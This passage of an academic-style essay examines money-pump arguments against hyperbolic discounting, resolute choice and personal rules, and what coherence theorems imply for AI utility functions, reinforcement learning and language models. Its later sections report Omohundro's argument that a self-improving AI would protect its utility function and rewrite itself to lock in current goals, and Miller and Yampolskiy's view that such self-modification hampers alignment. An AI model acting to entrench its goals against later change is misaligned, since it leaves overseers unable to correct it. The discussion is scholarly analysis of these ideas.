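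An agent can also avoid reversals by giving up time invariance, like the one that always counts delay from day 0. No trader can pump that agent, but Ahmed finds its growing patience odd, since it is unclear why Alice's concern for the next ten days should depend on how long she has already lived.

A model by P. D. Sozou, which Ahmed discusses in a note, suggests an answer. Suppose a reward is worth having only if the agent survives to collect it, and the agent doesn't know its own death rate. If its initial uncertainty about that rate follows an exponential distribution with mean k, its chance of surviving D days is 1/(1 + kD), which is Mazur's curve. With k = 1, the agent values the $60 and $100 on day 0 at 5.45 and 8.33, the same as the agent that reverses, so nobody could tell the two apart on that day. But if it is still alive on day 10, it has learned that its death rate is probably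 low. Its chance of surviving one more day is now 11/12, so the $100 is worth 91.67 and the agent waits for it.

This doesn't help Parfit, who was defending a preference for earlier well-being even when the later well-being is certain. Callender thinks that such "pure" time preference is too remote from real life to set a standard. Every actual person ages and gets closer to death as time passes, and an agent that did neither would be so unlike us that we could learn little from how it discounts about how we should.

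*A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* derives exponential discounting from two versions of the idea that time shouldn't matter. On the "tensed" version, an event's distance from the present shouldn't affect how one ranks it against others, which yields time consistency. On the "tenseless" version, its calendar date shouldn't matter, which yields time invariance. Anyone who accepts both must discount exponentially, whether or not a money pump is possible.

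The derivation constrains only the shape of the discount function, so an agent that discounts by 99 percent a day still meets its requirements. This fits poorly with the tradition behind the derivation, because Rawls used neutrality to condemn preferring a lesser present good to a greater future one, and a steep exponential discounter regularly does this. The paper notes that a stricter neutrality, under which the time between two rewards doesn't matter either, would rule out discounting altogether. It also favours the philosopher Katie Steele's suggestion that preferences about dates, like Strotz's for birthday champagne, belong in the utility function and that theorists should assume time invariance. On that approach, only the hyperbolic agent's change of mind still needs defending.

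### One self or several?

Hedden defends such an agent by judging each time-slice of a person (the person at one moment) separately. On this view, Monday's Alice and Tuesday's Alice each choose well by their own preferences, and there is no further self who could have made a mistake. He compares these cases to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both would rather neither defected than both did.

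Alice's case is exactly a prisoner's dilemma if both offers are certain to come. Monday's Alice does better by accepting, whether Tuesday's Alice refuses (112 against 108) or accepts (90 against 86). Tuesday's Alice also does better by accepting, whether Monday's Alice refused (74 against 72) or accepted (60 against 58). Yet each would prefer neither trade to both. People don't usually call a player irrational for defecting in a single round of this game.

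Gustafsson answers that a Prisoner's Dilemma requires players with different preferences, whereas the time-slices in his pumps all have the same preferences and so ought to be able to coordinate. This answer works for an agent whose cyclic preferences never change, but not for Alice, because her two selves have different preferences.

Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, makes a similar point with a married couple who share their assets but trade independently. Of three goods, she ranks y first, x second and z last, while he prefers z to y. If the couple start with x, a trader can get her to swap x for y, him to swap y for z, and her to swap z for x, charging a fee each time. The couple have paid to get back where they started, though neither has cyclic preferences or has chosen badly. Rabinowicz thinks it is desirable for a household to act as one, but not a requirement of rationality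 for each member, and he sees little difference between the couple and one person over time.

A person differs from a couple in that Monday's Alice will herself live through Thursday. Ahmed says she is cheating herself out of her own future well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) locates the puzzle in people who keep some concern throughout, such as a worker who always wants a decent retirement but spends each contribution as it falls due. Hedden's reply is most convincing when the selves have nothing in common. But Alice's selves agree that 60 and 60 is better than 50 and 50, and they lack a way to hold each other to it.

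### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen, in a 1990 book, and David Gauthier argued that a rational agent can already avoid exploitation by making a plan and keeping to it. As Rabinowicz describes McClennen's resolute chooser, it considers every outcome that some plan could reach, picks the one it currently judges best, and then carries out each step of the plan that leads there.

Suppose the trader charges $2 to swap the $60 claim for the $100 claim. The resolute agent pays on day 0, refuses to swap back on day 10, and collects $100 on day 11. By its day-0 preferences, this is worth 6.33 (8.33 less the $2), whereas the sophisticated agent that keeps its $60 claim has 5.45. The resolute agent therefore avoids the pump without paying for a binding contract.

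On day 10, however, it turns down $60 in favour of something it then values at $50. McClennen and Gauthier reply that it is rational to deliberate in whatever way serves one's concerns best, even when this doesn't recommend the best act at each moment. They apply this to Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. The billionaire pays in the morning, so by the afternoon you either have the money or you don't, and drinking gains you nothing. But if you know that you won't drink, you can't form the intention. Gauthier and McClennen conclude that you should drink, because you did well to adopt the plan. Many philosophers take that as a reason to reject the theory.

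Gauthier's defence fits the toxin case better than the $100 case. According to Gustafsson, Gauthier's rationale is that following the plan is better than never having adopted it. The toxin drinker would rather be ill and a million dollars richer than healthy without the money. On day 10, though, the agent with the $100 claim would rather never have made the plan, because it would then have $60 in hand plus the $2. The rationale does work for Alice if she plans to refuse both trades, because on Tuesday that outcome is worth 72 to her, compared with the 60 she would get without a plan.

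Michael Bratman, who also argues that plans carry rational weight, asks instead whether the agent will regret its choice at the end of the plan. This test favours keeping the $100 claim, since the agent will presumably be glad on day 11 that it waited. It doesn't favour drinking the toxin, since nobody would regret keeping the million and pouring the toxin away.

Gustafsson argues that resoluteness looks plausible only until someone explains how it works. His target is cyclic preferences, but most of his objections carry over:

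- If the agent refuses the $60 while still preferring it, all things considered, it acts irrationally at that moment. The benefits of having planned are already settled.
- If making the plan changes its preferences, so that on day 10 it really does prefer the $100, it escapes the pump only by giving up the preferences under attack. It is then no longer a time-invariant hyperbolic discounter.
- If the plan leaves it unable to swap back, it has precommitted, like Odysseus tied to the mast, and the original problem offered no mast.
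- If it cares about keeping plans for their own sake, it gives weight to something that no longer matters. The bare fact of having made a plan is no reason to carry it out.

The last objection is weaker here than in Gustafsson's own cases. His agent with cyclic preferences would have liked to depart from the plan's final step even when it made the plan. The hyperbolic agent made its plan because, on day 0, it wanted to hold the $100 claim on day 10. The two sides disagree about whether that earlier wish should still count on day 10, and Gustafsson's objection relies on the assumption that it shouldn't.

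Rabinowicz takes a position between the two camps. He rejects the complaint that a resolute agent has changed the problem by adding an option, because such an agent still faces each later choice and could depart from the plan, but doesn't. However, he regards this as a capacity for self-control, which varies between people, can be trained, and is easier to exercise over short periods. It is worth having, but a person who lacks it can still choose rationally at every moment. His own proposal, "wise choice", is to pick the best plan among those one expects to carry out if one adopts them. A wise chooser with strong resolve would take the $100 claim, while one who knew their resolve would fail would keep the $60.

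### Personal rules

In Ainslie's account of willpower (Ainslie, 2001, *Breakdown of will*), a person treats each choice as a precedent, because giving in today makes it less credible that they will hold out next time. Taking the $60 today then also means expecting to forgo larger rewards later. That expectation can make the person prefer to wait, so holding out doesn't require them to act against a present preference.

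Hyperbolic discounting makes this cost large enough to change the agent's choice. Suppose the agent faces the same choice every other day, four times in all, between $60 at once and $100 a day later. If it considers today's choice alone, it takes the $60, because it values the immediate $60 at 60 and the delayed $100 at 50. If it believes it will choose the same way each time, it compares 60 + 20 + 12 + 8.57 = 100.57 for taking the $60 with 50 + 25 + 16.67 + 12.5 = 104.17 for waiting, so it waits. An exponential discounter whose values halve daily would still take the $60, because the ratio stays at six to five however many choices are in the bundle.

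Gustafsson's objection to acting against one's preference does not apply here, because the agent that waits prefers to wait. But the rule depends on what the agent believes about itself. If it can convince itself that today is an exception, it will compare 60 with 50 again. A single offer of $60 or $100 also gives it no series of choices to protect. Even in a series, the rule is safer when the agent doesn't know which choice is the last, because it can fail if the agent does know. The agent will take the $60 at the last choice whatever it did before, so the choice before that sets no precedent worth protecting, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier choice.

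Ainslie offers personal rules as a remedy for hyperbolic discounting, not a defence of it. In a passage quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Breakdown of Will*, he says people discount by "a different formula than the one that's obviously rational". He also admits, in *The Subjective Experience of Intertemporal Bargaining* (2012), that people experience themselves as basically unitary and have hardly noticed the bundling that he thinks is central to forming intentions. The remedy has drawbacks too, since he traces compulsive behaviour to the same rules.

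## What does the argument show about the utility functions of AI systems?

Writers on AI use the money pump to predict that sophisticated systems are likely to maximise expected utility (the probability-weighted average of the values an agent gives to outcomes). Bales sets out the reasoning in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*. Unless an agent maximises expected utility, someone can offer it a series of trades that guarantees it a loss. Being exploitable plausibly gets in the way of acting competently, and sophisticated systems are likely to act competently. Whether the argument rules out hyperbolic discounting in an advanced machine depends on which losses it covers.

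The argument's best-known advocates were thinking of losses other than those from time inconsistency. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro uses the word "vulnerability" for anything that uses up an agent's resources without benefiting it by its own standards. *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (Omohundro 2007) describes three vulnerabilities: having circular preferences among known outcomes, accepting bets that are sure to lose when the odds are known (roulette), and accepting such bets when the odds are unknown (a horse race). An agent with none of these, he concludes, must behave as a rational economic agent. The three don't include a preference that reverses as time passes. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009) transcribes a 2008 talk that repeats the circular example and doesn't mention discounting.

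Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* doesn't mention hyperbolic discounting, but one of its money pumps charges the victim at two different times. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90 percent chance of $5 million, yet prefer a 45 percent chance of $5 million to a 50 percent chance of $1 million. The second choice is the same as the first, except that it is offered only if a coin lands tails. Someone with these preferences will pay a penny before the toss to switch from the $1 million gamble to the $5 million one, then pay another penny to switch back if the coin lands tails.

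That closely resembles the pump with $60 and $100. But here the preferences conflict before the coin toss, because they break the independence axiom, under which mixing the same third prospect into two options shouldn't change their ranking. By contrast, the hyperbolic agent's day-0 preferences break no axiom of expected utility.

### A different utility function every day

In the standard theorem, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit expected-utility maximisation if and only if they satisfy four axioms. Besides independence, these are completeness (the agent prefers one of any two gambles or is indifferent between them), transitivity (if X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z) and continuity (roughly, no gamble is infinitely better than another).

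With k = 1, the hyperbolic agent values a stream of payments x(t) on day 0 at

U₀ = Σ x(t) / (1 + t)

and on day 10 it values what remains at

U₁₀ = Σ x(t) / (1 + t − 10).

If an AI system ranks gambles by the expected value of U₀ on day 0 and of U₁₀ on day 10, it satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms on both days. On day 0 it would give up its $60 claim for any chance of the $100 better than about 65 percent. On day 10 it wouldn't give up the $60 even for a certain $100. Each choice maximizes expected utility under that day's function. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applies to a single set of preferences, so it doesn't imply that U₁₀ must match U₀, and anyone who wants that requirement has to assume it separately.

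Thornley (2023) argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility or else risk choosing dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if an available alternative is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for instance, assumes its axioms and doesn't involve exploitation.

One reply to the essay offers a small theorem of the missing kind. Suppose a function gives the amount an agent would pay to move from any possible world to any other. If no cycle of moves can drain the agent's money, its preferences can't be circular. The commenter adds that this set-up implicitly assumes that the prices don't depend on time. The hyperbolic agent has no such fixed prices, since it will pay to leave the $60 world for the $100 world and, ten days later, pay to return. Thornley accepts the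 theorem but replies that ruling out cycles falls well short of establishing expected utility. The discussion in *A confusion about preference orderings* makes the more general point that pumps involving successive decisions assume preferences that stay fixed or change only in some specified way. Hyperbolic discounting specifies how the preferences change, so the trader can predict when the agent will pay to switch back.

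Thornley mainly challenges completeness. Someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and still have none if the egg comes with an extra dollar. They might then trade the egg and the dollar for the album, and the album for the egg alone, losing the dollar. Thornley proposes that agents never choose an option that is worse than one they have already turned down. He shows that an agent with foresight and transitive preferences can follow this rule without acting against a preference.

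The rule would also stop the hyperbolic pump, but the agent would have to act against its preference at the time. Suppose the agent pays $2 on day 0 for the $100 claim, and on day 10 the trader asks $5 to swap back. The rule forbids the swap, because $60 less $7 in fees is worse than the $60 the agent gave up. But on day 10 the agent values swapping at 55 and waiting at 50, so it can follow the rule only by being resolute. Thornley's proof doesn't cover this case, because it relies on preferences that stay the same throughout.

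### What a hyperbolic agent would turn itself into

Omohundro's second argument doesn't need a trader. Markets and evolution remove only the weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting, whereas a self-improving system would look for weaknesses and fix them before anyone exploited them. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, calls any irrationality an opportunity for self-improvement. He also expects a system to protect its utility function, because a future version with different goals would serve its present goals badly.

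It isn't obvious what a hyperbolic discounter should protect as its utility function. The function could be the formula A/(1 + kD), with the delay D always counted from the present, but keeping that formula guarantees that the agent's day-10 self will want something different. It could instead be the agent's day-0 ranking of dated rewards, which the agent can keep only by changing the formula. Omohundro's reasoning favours changing the formula, because the agent judges any rewrite by what it wants now.

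If the agent can rewrite itself on day 0 and knows how its preferences would otherwise shift, it would give each calendar date t the weight that date has on day 0, 1/(1 + kt), and keep those weights fixed. It would become the agent that always counts delay from day 0. It would still make the first swap, but as an ordinary purchase, and it would keep the $100 claim when day 10 comes. To get the claim back, the trader would have to hand over the $60 and at least another $31.67.

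It would be a mistake for the agent to make itself exponential instead. Suppose it expects two choices, one between $60 on day 1 and $80 on day 2, and one between $60 on day 10 and $80 on day 11. On day 0 it wants the $60 from the first pair (30 against 26.67) and the $80 from the second (5.45 against 6.67). These are the choices that each possible successor would make when the time came:

| Successor | Day 1 or day 2 | Day 10 or day 11 |
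|---|---|---|
| Unchanged hyperbolic agent | $60 | $60 |
| Exponential, daily factor below 0.75 | $60 | $60 |
| Exponential, daily factor above 0.75 | $80 | $80 |
| Day-0 weights, frozen by date | $60 | $80 |

Only the last does what the agent wants on day 0. (A beta-delta agent is a special case. Its frozen weights from day 1 onward are βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on, which shrink by the same factor each day. By freezing them it does become exponential, starting tomorrow.)

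The frozen successor is time-consistent but not time-invariant. By day 100 it values $100 due tomorrow at $99.02. Its patience depends on how long ago the rewrite happened, so two copies of the same program that rewrote themselves on different days could disagree permanently. The rewrite precommits the agent on all later choices at once, according to its preferences at the time. An agent that waited until day 10 to rewrite itself would therefore lock in its preference for the $60.

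Miller and Yampolskiy draw a similar conclusion about artificial general intelligence in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*. They think a system that knows it will disagree with its future self is not necessarily irrational, but may try to change its future preferences or restrict its future choices. In their view, this makes the system harder to align with human values.

### Lattimore and Hutter's condition

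Which discount functions, then, keep an agent's plans stable? Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, answer this for agents that act in discrete steps, in any environment with finitely many actions and observations. They let the discount function change with the agent's age. Write w(k, t) for the weight that the agent gives, on day k, to a reward on day t. Its plans are time-consistent in every environment if and only if, for each k, there is a number α(k) such that

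w(k, t) = α(k) · w(0, t) for every t from k onward.

In other words, each day's weights must be the first day's weights multiplied by a single number, α. Frozen weights meet this condition because they never change, so α is always 1. Hyperbolic weights don't meet it, because they grow at different rates. On day 0 the agent weights days 10 and 11 at 1/11 and 1/12, and on day 10 it weights them at 1 and 1/2, so the first weight has grown elevenfold and the second only sixfold.

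One direction of the proof is easy, since multiplying every weight by the same number changes no ranking. For the other direction, if the weights on two dates have grown by different factors by day k, we can choose rewards on those dates between which the agent was indifferent on day 0. The agent is no longer indifferent on day k, so a slightly different pair of rewards will produce a reversal. If the weights also depend only on delay, only exponential discounting meets the condition, as Strotz found. In a later paper, *General Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter defend age-dependent weights on the ground that they fit many agents best, particularly humans.

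The condition also determines which agents are vulnerable to a pump like Alice's, which works despite foresight. Suppose the hyperbolic agent expects to have plenty of money on days 10 and 11, and knows that two offers are coming whatever it does. On day 0 it can give up $10 on day 10 for $11 on day 11, and it accepts because 11/12 is slightly more than 10/11. On day 10 it can give up $12 on day 11 for $7 immediately, and it accepts because it now values the $12 at only $6. It ends up $3 poorer on day 10 and $1 poorer on day 11. If utility is linear in money, a trader can construct such a pair of offers whenever the condition fails. An agent that always acts on its current preferences and can't bind itself must therefore satisfy the condition to be safe from every such pair, but it can do so with any weights, including the frozen hyperbola.

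Some inconsistent agents lose out even when no trader exploits them. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that gives full weight to rewards at this step and the next, and none to later ones. It can collect a reward only once, and the reward is worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. At every step it prefers to wait one more step, so it never collects anything. An exponential discounter eventually takes the reward. So does the hyperbolic agent with k = 1, which takes the 1/2 immediately because waiting for the 2/3 is worth only 1/3 to it.

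For an agent that knows it is inconsistent, Lattimore and Hutter treat each day's self as a separate player and look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a policy that no single self wants to depart from. They prove that at least one exists, provided the expected value of the distant future shrinks to zero, but there may be several. The agent that otherwise never collects has two: it can collect at odd-numbered steps, which gives the first self 1/2, or at even-numbered steps, which lets the first self look forward to 2/3. Lattimore and Hutter regard this ambiguity as another reason to build agents with consistent discounting.

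Another of their examples bears directly on whether a foresighted agent acts as if it had one utility function. The first self can take a reward of 4 at once, or take 1 and leave the next move to the second self, who can take 3 and stop or take 1 and then 3. By the first self's weights these three outcomes are worth 8, 5 and 9. The second self would take the 3 and stop, so the first self takes the 4. Now cut that tempting 3 to 1. The second self will carry on, and the first self goes for the 9. Both the 8 and the 9 were available all along, and only an option that the first self never wanted has changed. Using a version of this example, Lattimore and Hutter prove that no single set of discount weights can reproduce equilibrium behaviour in general. (Some more complicated utility function, defined over whole histories, might still fit.)

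Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIµ Implementation*, simulated agents with exponential, hyperbolic and power-law discounting in a simple environment that the agents already understood, and reproduced several of the theoretical results. Later work, including *Markov decision processes with time-varying geometric discounting*, lets the exponential discount rate change from step to step and again models the agent's selves as players in a game.

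### Why reinforcement learning uses a fixed discount factor

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, designers usually multiply a reward by a constant γ between 0 and 1 for each step it is delayed. This is called exponential discounting, and it simplifies the arithmetic. The value of a situation is the reward now plus γ times the value of the next situation, so the program can store one value per situation and plan backward from those values.

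The shortcut relies on Bellman's principle of optimality, under which the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from wherever it starts. *On Time-Consistent Solution to Time-Inconsistent Linear-Quadratic Optimal Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2017) explains why the principle fails under hyperbolic discounting. Exponential weights multiply, so the two-day weight is the square of the one-day weight, but this isn't true of hyperbolic weights. With k = 1, the agent values $100 two days away at $33.33. If it worked backward one day at a time, it would value the money at $50 tomorrow and therefore $25 today.

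Lattimore and Hutter list further advantages of a constant discount factor γ. A dollar a day for ever is worth $10 when γ is 0.9. Under hyperbolic discounting, its value is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, so the agent may have no best policy. A constant factor also represents a fixed interest rate, or a constant chance 1 − γ of dying at each step.

None of these reasons involves traders. A reinforcement learner with a fixed discount factor has consistent goals because its designers found them convenient, so its consistency is no evidence that competition or self-improvement makes machines consistent. Designers also tolerate some inconsistency. Game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead have the same kind of moving horizon as the agent that never collects its reward. Lattimore and Hutter say that serious trouble seems rare in practice, presumably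 because few games reward endless postponement. They also prove that the loss, judged by the agent's first-day weights, is small when its weights change little from one step to the next, so rounding errors in γ do little harm.

### Discounting in language models

The discount factor in a training algorithm doesn't determine how a language model will choose between sums of money, since the model has also learned from human writing. *LLM economicus?* (2024) estimated what immediate sum each model treated as equal to a delayed one, for amounts up to $1,000 and delays from one month to 50 years, and fitted the curve x/(1 + kd) to the results across 217 settings. Every model discounted more steeply than people do.

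The study describes the models as "much more irrational than rational" on this measure, though it acknowledges that there is no agreed rational rate. But steep discounting alone doesn't expose an agent to the two-swap pump. The comparisons also can't show a preference reversal, because they all involve an immediate payment and don't include a choice between two delayed payments, or a second choice once the earlier payment has fallen due.

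Choices made on a single date could, however, tell us more about a model than about a person. People's circumstances change between interviews, which is why their answers on one date predict so little about their answers on the next. A model with fixed weights and no record of earlier conversations is time-invariant by construction, because an offer of $60 now or $100 tomorrow produces the same prompt on day 10 as on day 0 and, apart from randomness, the same answer. If it takes the $60 but prefers the $100 when both payments are ten days further off, a trader could expect it to switch. A model that can read its earlier choice might keep to it, so a test of the pump would have to make both offers, at real prices, to a model that remembers the first.
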